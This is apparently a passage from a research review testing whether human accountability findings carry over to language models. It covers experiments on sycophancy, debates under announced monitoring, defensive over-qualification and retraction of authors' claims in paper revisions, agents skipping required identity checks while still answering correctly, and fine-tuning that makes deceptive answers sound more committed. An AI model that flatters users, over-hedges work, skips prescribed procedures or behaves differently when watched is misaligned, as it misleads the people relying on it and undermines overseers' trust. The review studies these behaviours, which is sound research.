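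Adding a vector to the model's internal activations changed its behavior. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then ranked the activities with Elo scores, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The vectors also affected how often the model was sycophantic. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions*, activating "happy", "loving" and "calm" led it to agree with inaccurate statements.

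These emotions fit an affable person who agrees to avoid spoiling the mood, rather than someone who agrees for fear of disapproval. Both motives are social, but critics of the analogy usually have the fearful one in mind. The experiment shows that such states can cause agreement when researchers impose them, but it is less clear how much of the model's ordinary agreement they explain.

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these are functional emotions. They think the vectors may represent emotion concepts and influence the next word much as any other part of the context does. In their view, nothing in the model narrows its attention, speeds up its decisions or changes its motivation for the length of an episode, as fear does in a person.

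Sofroniew and colleagues' findings partly support them. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, including a story character's, and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of how the assistant or anyone else feels. A motive to win approval would have to last at least as long as the conversation. It might last that long without being continuously active, because the model can use its earlier representations each time it produces a word.

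## Experiments on observation, unknown audiences and careful thinking

People who expected to justify themselves to an audience with unknown views thought in more complex ways and did not shift their own views. The third prediction is that models will do the same. No published experiment seems to have tested this. In a direct test, researchers would tell a model that it must justify its view to someone whose opinions it doesn't know, then measure how complex its reasoning is, how much it criticises its own position, or how biased its judgments are. In the closest studies, researchers told models that someone was watching them or asked them to write for a critical reader.

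### Debates under observation

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo ran 100 debates in which four GPT-5.2 agents with identical prompts spent ten rounds discussing whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. Each debate used one of five descriptions of who was watching, with 20 debates for each description. The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The table shows how much this ratio rose between the first round and the last.

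| What the prompt said about observers | Rise in vocabulary diversity | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating the debate | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| The debate is monitored and evaluated (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is monitoring it, with no humans observing | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring it | 20.6% | 1,198 |
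| University researchers are the audience but are not monitoring it | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Diversity rose by about a fifth even in unmonitored debates, so monitoring added at most about four points. The overall test gave modest evidence that the five descriptions differed in effect (p = .031). After correction for multiple comparisons, only one pair differed significantly, university monitoring and the passive audience (p = .034). The difference between monitored and unmonitored debates, which matters most here, was not significant. Neither was the difference between human and automated monitors, although the authors conclude that human evaluation has the stronger effect. The paper also describes the automated condition inconsistently, in one place as a reworded version of the unmonitored one.

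Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that a second run of four of the conditions gave almost the same averages, with three of the four matching to a tenth of a percentage point. This is closer than an ordinary repeat should produce. Individual debates within a condition had a standard deviation of five to eight points, so the averages of two independent runs of 20 debates would usually differ by a point or two.

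Even a large and reliable effect on vocabulary would provide little evidence about the third prediction. "Capital punishment is barbaric, cruel, vile and wrong" repeats no word, so it has the highest possible type-token ratio, 1, but it presents only one side of the issue. "The death penalty protects victims, but the death penalty also kills innocent people, so the penalty should need certain proof" has a lower ratio, 0.75 (15 different words out of 20), but it presents two considerations and connects them, which is what integrative complexity measures.

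The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's messages averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for people's messages. The AI text was more complex than the human text on every listed measure except this ratio.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo don't present the ratio as a measure of better thinking. When they read the debates closely, they found the same philosophical positions at a similar depth under all five descriptions. The agents monitored by university researchers mainly organised their arguments differently, with more numbered lists and headings. If anything, this counts against the third prediction, though nobody scored the debates for complexity. The agents also weren't told they would have to explain themselves. Their prompts stated that researchers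 were evaluating their "ethical alignment" and how they represented their own nature, which may have had an unusual effect in a debate about AI consciousness.

### Writing for a critical reader

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied something close to preemptive self-criticism in how models revise academic papers. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 pre-ChatGPT computer science papers and asked 12 models to revise each paragraph to hold up under peer review. Another model then counted qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph, such as a new warning that the results do not establish a conclusion.

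Recent GPT models added many of these. In paragraphs that analyse results, GPT-6 Astra's versions contained 1.30 per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the authors' originals and 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's versions. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9 percent of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1 percent.

To test whether the models were correcting overstated claims or anticipating a reviewer's criticism, the researchers varied the request given to six of them. When the prompt asked only for polishing, no model qualified claims more than the authors themselves had. Mentioning peer review increased the amount of qualification, and asking the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the largest effect. Asking it to maximise the chance of acceptance had a much smaller effect. This weakens the case that a wish for approval drives the behaviour,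 although a writer who wants a paper accepted also has a reason to state its claims boldly.

Liao and colleagues then asked three models for a scientifically accurate paragraph, without mentioning review. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many qualifications as they had for peer review, and GPT-6 Astra added about 80 percent as many. Most of the effect therefore comes from a request to check the claims. Naming a reviewer's concerns had an extra effect, but that isn't clear evidence of anticipation either, because the prompt directly told the model to deal with objections.

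One of the polishing prompts comes closer to a bare announcement. It said the paragraph was part of a submission to a top conference, which implies demanding readers with unknown views, and it didn't ask for any checking. The prompt had no effect on qualifications. This is only slight evidence against the third prediction, because a request to polish also implies that the model should leave the claims alone.

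Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers. Its retractions mostly corrected overstatements, but most of the added qualifications the students checked gave a careful reader no useful information. Accountable people made much the same mistake in the dilution experiment, where they let useless details influence their judgments.

AI reviewers gave higher scores to revisions that addressed a reviewer's concerns, and lower scores when the researchers removed only the qualifications. Human readers in a small study found the same revisions harder to read. Training a model with AI reviewers like these as judges would reward defensive writing, and the model could learn it without expecting anyone to question its work.

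Other procedures give the model actual objections. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed a paragraph and then revised it to meet its own criticisms, it retracted 25 percent of the authors' claims in the first round, compared with 1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *FOR-Prompting*, Zhang, Zhang and Dai (2025) had one agent propose an answer and another question it without suggesting corrections. On school mathematics problems, this method improved on a single direct prompt and matched the accuracy of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. These results show how models respond to objections they already have, not whether expecting objections leads them to think of some.

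### Scoring complexity automatically

Human coders scored the 1989 experiment, which would be slow for thousands of model answers. Researchers have tried to automate scoring for years, but specialists in integrative complexity warned that it "does not rely on simple content-counting rules". *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019), which quotes that warning, describes a program that uses the grammatical structure of sentences. On the official test for human scorers, the program did almost 25 percent better than earlier ones. Another tool, AutoIC, searches for signs of complexity such as "however", which often introduces an opposing view, and "in addition", which often introduces a supporting one.

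Language models can instead judge what a passage means. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), including Tetlock, spent about $400 to have GPT-4o score 55,463 explanations from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The model scored each explanation 0, 1 or 2 on each of 60 patterns of reasoning, including dialectical reasoning, confirmation bias and oversimplification.

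The researchers combined these scores into one measure of quality and compared it with forecast accuracy. The correlation was .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters over a season. For a measure built from older methods, including AutoIC's complexity scores, the correlations were .06 and .39. So the new scores capture something about good judgment, but researchers would have to check them against trained human coders on the original seven-point scale before using them to measure integrative complexity.

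The choice of scorer would matter too. Scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at .65, well below the .87 between the two coders in 1989, though the scales differ. A model that expects scrutiny might also write more, and a scorer might mistake the extra length for complexity. Human ratings of the forecasters' explanations correlated at .62 with a measure of their length. That measure was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts.

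With a validated scorer, the missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could ask a model about several policy controversies and vary one sentence of the prompt. They could tell the model that nobody will read its answer, that a person will read it, or that it will have to explain its view to that person, whose opinions the prompt never reveals. In a fourth version, they could tell it to consider objections without mentioning an audience. If expecting a conversation made the answers more complex than expecting only a reader did, and the model's positions did not shift, the result would support the third prediction. The fourth version would show how much complexity the scorer can detect when a model is certainly trying to produce it.

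The wording would have to be unlike that of Tetlock's published experiments, because a model that recognises a study can reproduce its result from memory. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested models on several classic findings from psychology and reports that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment.

### Responsibility without questions

Developers of multi-agent systems sometimes tell an agent that it is responsible for a result. This does not necessarily make the agent accountable, because it may not expect to be questioned about the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs below a set limit. It was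 impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

A team of agents, with one manager and eight programmers, usually chose a less safe compromise than a single agent running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably make teams as safe as the single agent. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

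The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Across the models, single agents scored an estimated 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The safety lead made all three more likely. But the lead was given a specific job, and no agent expected to explain its decisions afterwards, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of a clear assignment than for the effect of accountability.

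Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, varied the wording of responsibility more directly. Agents in a simulated supply chain were told either that the duty to report faults was individual or that it was shared. Arslan predicted that shared responsibility would do more damage as more companies took part, but found no such pattern in either of two models, with 345,600 requests to each. This result concerns only whether the difference between individual and shared responsibility grows with the number of companies, not whether there is a difference. Here too, nobody was going to question the agents.

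### Judging the reasoning or the result

The fifth prediction concerns process and outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 human forecasters in the last season of the forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mixture of the two. Over ten months, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

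All the forecasters received the same forecasting training. Those under outcome accountability then learned that only their accuracy would count. Those under process accountability were scored half on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations.

The researchers averaged the forecasts in each condition and measured the error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. Outcome accountability gave the lowest error, 0.277, followed by the mixture at 0.297 and process accountability at 0.330. But the explanations written under process accountability did more to improve the accuracy of the people who read them.

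A separate group with no accountability scored 0.411, worse than the 0.282 of its own comparison group under outcome accountability. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign people to that group at random, so this is weaker evidence that accountability itself helps. They add that process accountability might have looked better with different guidelines.

Developers of language models face a similar choice about what to reward. In outcome-based training, a solution to a mathematics problem gets one score, based on its final answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole solution more probable, including any faulty steps. In process-based training, each step gets its own score, so a faulty step can lose credit even when the final answer is right.

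In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding a model's reasoning steps with rewarding only its final answer on school mathematics problems. Both methods led to similar rates of wrong answers, but models rewarded only for the answer more often reached the right one through faulty reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that on harder problems, a reward model trained on judgments of individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

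The comparison with people holds in one respect, since a person or a model judged only on outcomes is free to reach them by any route, including a bad one. The two sets of findings differ because a grader can check a step in a proof, but nobody knows in advance which steps lead to a good forecast about North Korea. Rules about process are therefore more likely to hold a forecaster back.

But the forecasters knew before they started what they would have to answer for, and the fifth prediction is about that knowledge. Step-by-step rewards, like rewards for agreement, can change what a model does without making it expect to answer for anything. In that case, "process accountability" means only that the model's steps are scored.

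Evaluations of finished models have the same limit. *CXBench* (2026) tested seven models in 840 runs of customer-service tasks in regulated industries. The models reached the right result in 69 percent of runs, but they also followed the required procedure in only 14 percent. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that, in one set of tasks modelled on banks' identity checks, agents had skipped every prescribed check in 31 to 49 percent of the cases they answered correctly. Giving agents the procedure one step at a time nearly eliminated such answers, partly because the new system left them less freedom to skip steps. Scoring the procedure reveals these failures, but neither study tested whether a model behaves better when it expects such scoring.

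One experiment, in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), tested something like outcome accountability. Some prompts stated that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. In the basic version of the system, the share of tasks completed correctly was 3.3 percentage points lower with this message, a difference well within chance (p = .62). The models already succeeded every time on most types of task, so they had no room to improve on those. The message also combined the prospect of evaluation with competition and a threat, and the study did not include a matching message that someone would judge the reasoning.

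Sometimes accountability is only a label in the software. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested teams in which one agent carried the tag "Accountable", borrowed from a chart managers use to divide up work. Moving the tag to another agent changed the results only in a system that had the tagged agent write the final answer, because the move changed which model wrote it.

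### Overconfidence and order effects

Expecting to justify their judgments made people less overconfident and less attached to first impressions. No study seems to have tested whether this expectation has the same effect on models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident, claiming 88 percent confidence on average but being right 79 percent of the time. The paper suggests that prompts encouraging self-criticism might help, but it did not test this.

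*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and found that more specific prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9 percent. This is an effect of clearer instructions, not of accountability. The instruction "check your answer for errors" gives the model a task. If the prompt is instead "an expert will ask you about your answer tomorrow", the model has only a description of a situation and would have to infer that checking is worthwhile.

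In people, accountability mainly helps with errors caused by thinking too little, which is probably not what causes models' biases. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 business decisions, each in a neutral version and in one designed to trigger a known human bias. The models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than comparable models that didn't, and bias did not reliably fall as they reasoned for longer. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, ran in the same direction as in people. Having models restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five relevant items, but with so few items the result fell just short of significance (p = .057).

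*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that more reasoning did generally reduce another bias, recency bias, which is a tendency to favour whichever option comes last. But *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that too much reasoning made models worse at estimating how confident climate experts were in particular statements. So if the prospect of being questioned only made a model reason for longer, it might reduce order effects but leave anchoring and overconfidence unchanged, or make them worse.

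## Experiments on positions the model has already taken

The fourth prediction is that a speaker who must justify a position it has already stated will reason about it in a simpler, more one-sided way. In the 1989 experiment, people's thinking became simpler only when they had both taken a position and expected to justify it. Research on language models has focused mostly on the first condition. Several teams have shown a model its own earlier answer, or one it supposedly gave, and measured whether it keeps that answer, but they did not tell the model that anyone would ask for a justification.

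### When a model can see its first answer

Unlike a person, a language model has no memory of an answer it has just given beyond the text in front of it, so researchers can erase that memory by removing the answer from the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used this to study how models change their answers. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then either left the first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx", and asked for a final answer.

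The second prompt also included advice from a fictional language model. The adviser's answer matched the first answer, differed from it, or was also blanked out. Its stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 percent. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options.

Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the adviser gave no answer, the model never changed a first answer that was visible. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though that answer added no information about the city.

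The table shows the results when the adviser disagreed. The last column compares the loss of confidence when the first answer was hidden with the loss that Bayes' rule prescribes.

| Model | Changed a hidden answer | Changed a visible answer | Confidence gained by seeing the answer | Loss of confidence, as a multiple of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 | 2.58 |
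| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.18 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

Suppose a model is 80 percent confident, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks the other option. The model's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63 percent, and it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as much, to about 37 percent, the model would switch.

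Agreement from the adviser had roughly the effect it should have had (1.1 times the ideal for Gemma 3 12B), so the models overreacted mainly to criticism. Gemma even followed advice that was no better than a coin toss. When the adviser was right only half the time and the first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77 percent.

### Why its own answer carries weight

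Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma just copies whatever answer it sees. They asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answers 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its own answers, so its final answer still depended on the question.

The effect of seeing the first answer disappeared when the prompt said that the answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2 percent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model, like people, has a drive for self-consistency.

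The result also has a less psychological explanation. The prompt said the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma less reason to rely on the other model's answer. A model would behave the same way if it treated its own earlier answer as a summary of the information it has and another model's answer as a guess. The researchers suggest that a visible answer may stand in for the evidence behind it, and neither explanation requires the model to respond to an audience.

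Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found that a model's earlier answer influences its answers to different questions. He inserted "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn as the answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked another, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. Across 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 open models, the first answer shifted the second although nobody had asked for consistency. In every model, deleting a single direction from the internal activity removed at least 83 percent of the effect. Three of the models had only been pretrained, so the effect can arise without training on human ratings.

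In some cases, the earlier text may not fully explain why a model keeps to a position. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT became more favourable to Vladimir Putin after writing in support of him. Lehr, a researcher on the study, accepts that positive words in a conversation would lead to more positive words later. But that doesn't explain why the effect was much larger when the model was given a sense of choice. In people, too, a freely chosen act changes attitudes more than a required one. The model may have learned this pattern from human writing, although Lehr doubts that ordinary language contains it. The experiment varied choice and did not test accountability.

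### Positions the model never took

In these experiments, the earlier answer was usually the model's own or one it had written at someone's request. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested whether a false claim about an earlier answer would have the same effect. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether breaking a promise to prevent serious harm is acceptable, and recorded each model's preferred position on a seven-point scale. They then asked again, adding a false statement that the model, the user or another AI had previously taken a different position.

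The table shows how often the models gave the planted position more probability than the one they had originally preferred. The last column covers the trials in which a model had adopted the planted position, and gives the share in which it still favoured that position after an argument for its original view.

| Model | Attributed to the model | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI | Still favoured after the argument |
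|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.2% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 47% |

No model followed the user's supposed answer more than its own, which counts against the idea that models simply defer to users. In GPT-4o, much of the effect depended on the word "your". On a smaller set of dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the position 81 percent of the time after "Note that your previous answer was" and 13 percent of the time without "your".

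The effect of ownership was far weaker in most of the other models. GPT-4o's initial preferences were among the most decided of the eight, so firmer opinions in the other models don't explain the difference. Newer models seem to distinguish better between a report about the past and a request. GPT-5.4 moved to the planted position in 12 percent of trials when the line described its previous answer, but in 85 percent when the line told it to consider that position. For GPT-4o, the figures were 90 and 76 percent.

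Wang and Koch interpret the last column as a sign of commitment, meaning that a model sometimes keeps defending a position it didn't originally choose. The procedure gives only weak support for this. The argument came in a separate request, which repeated the line that had planted the position, so a model could have ended up with that position because the line influenced it again. Commitment should also have made positions attributed to the model itself survive more often than the others, but in GPT-4o about 24 percent survived whichever source the prompt had named.

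### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to stand by an answer as much as the answer's correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and report how sure they were. The models learned only afterwards that they could either show the answer to a user, who was fictitious, or say "I don't know".

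Kumaran compared how well reported confidence predicted the choice to show or withhold an answer with how well it predicted correctness. For the choice, the score was the probability that a randomly chosen shown answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen withheld one. The score for correctness compared correct and wrong answers in the same way, and 0.5 on either score is equivalent to guessing. On average, reported confidence scored 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer options showed no such gap.

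If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict the choice better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only an imperfect estimate of correctness. To rule out this trivial explanation for a gap, Kumaran took the four models that answered without reasoning and removed the part of their reported confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice (a median of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier could also predict the choice from the model's internal activity right after it answered, before it was offered the choice. This classifier scored 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a similar one that predicted correctness.

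The study shows that models form something like a readiness to commit to an answer. It does not show that an audience affects this readiness, because the user was present in every version of the choice. Although standing by an answer in front of a user sounds close to accountability, nobody was going to ask the model for its reasons.

Training can make a model appear more ready to defend its answers. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) defines commitment as how strongly a model stands behind an answer and would defend it if challenged. Preference fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the share of deceptive answers that showed high commitment from 5 to 40 percent on one test and from 8 to 37 percent on another. The models' reported belief in the answers hardly changed. Readers comparing two deceptive answers also tended to prefer the more committed one.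 If raters generally like firm answers, training on their approval could make a model sound sure at first and still teach it to agree when a user objects.

### When models keep an answer and when they give way

The change-of-mind study suggests that two separate effects combine to determine whether a model keeps its answer or gives way. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence by about 0.21, and opposing advice lowered it by about 0.48. With both present, the model's final confidence was only 0.09 above the ideal, because the two errors largely cancelled out. GPT-4o gained less confidence from seeing its answer and reacted more strongly to opposing advice, so it ended 0.25 below the ideal and usually switched. Both models would have looked stubborn in a test without opposing advice.

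A user's disagreement affects a model's verdict much more when the model was unsettled to begin with. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) replayed conversations in which eleven commercial models had judged whether someone's action was wrong, with and without one added remark from the user. Across ten of the models, a fairly confident contrary opinion from the user had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on cases where the model's repeated answers were divided than on cases where they all agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 reversed its verdict on nearly all of the ten cases where its answers were most divided, while Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdict on any kind of case.

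How often a model reverses its position also depends on the form of the objection, and the effect differs between models. A contrary opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of reversal by 38 points, but a mild challenge that named no alternative raised it by only 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 3 and 15 points. Across the models, susceptibility to one kind of objection was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other. Giving way under challenge therefore involves at least two tendencies, as the work on attention heads also suggested.

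Huang and Zhang also tested whether models are less likely to change an answer after writing a justification for it. They put either a bare verdict or a verdict with the model's own reasons into the conversation. When the user made no remark, including the reasons made models noticeably more likely to repeat the verdict. When the user gave a contrary opinion, the reasons helped much less, reducing the opinion's effect by an average of 3 points compared with a bare verdict. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, had much of the same effect as the reasons. This suggests that the effect mostly did not depend on the content of the models' earlier arguments.

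*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) makes it less safe to infer that raters are the reason a model gives way. Huang and Cai tested 741 versions of 30 open models, saved over the course of training. In each test they planted a verdict, such as "wrong" for someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and then had the user express an opinion, challenge the verdict or make a neutral remark.

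Most of the models already tended to give way to a contrary opinion before post-training, the stage that includes learning from human preferences. In OLMo-3 7B, a contrary opinion raised the probability of a reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The increase reached 59 points soon after the developers introduced data containing instructions. Later training raised or lowered the tendency by a median of 11 points.

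Those instruction data may include text from assistants that had learned from raters, so raters could still have had an indirect influence. Another study, which Huang and Cai cite, found that pretrained models rarely abandoned correct answers after a challenge that gave no reasons, whereas post-trained models did so more often. That kind of backing down is more plausibly learned from approval.

### Commitment without an audience to answer to

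No published study appears to vary both whether a model has taken a position and whether it expects to justify that position. Huang and Cai come closest. Some of their prompts contain a planted verdict, which the user's opinion may support or oppose, but they don't vary whether the model will have to justify its position to the user. In the audit experiment, a superior questioned the model's figure, but every model had already given an estimate and none expected questions.

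These studies also mostly measure whether a model keeps its answer and how confident it is, not how complex or one-sided its thinking is. The two can differ, because a person can keep an opinion after weighing both sides carefully, and a model can abandon one after a one-sided argument. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines content more directly, adapting human tests of memory and evaluation for 19 models. Some models attributed qualities to the options, or evaluated them, in ways that favoured their initial choice. This resembles defensive bolstering, but it arises from making a choice rather than from having to answer for it.

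A proper test would need four groups of prompts, varying whether the model first states its view on a policy and whether it expects to explain that view to someone. The model should learn about any audience before stating its view, and the view should be its own, because it may easily disown a planted one. Researchers would score its thoughts on the issue for complexity. They should not ask it to defend its view, because that would produce one-sided text in every group. The result would match the human one if the model's thoughts became simpler only when it had stated a view and expected to explain it. If stating a view simplified them even without an audience, models would have a consistency effect that does not depend on accountability.
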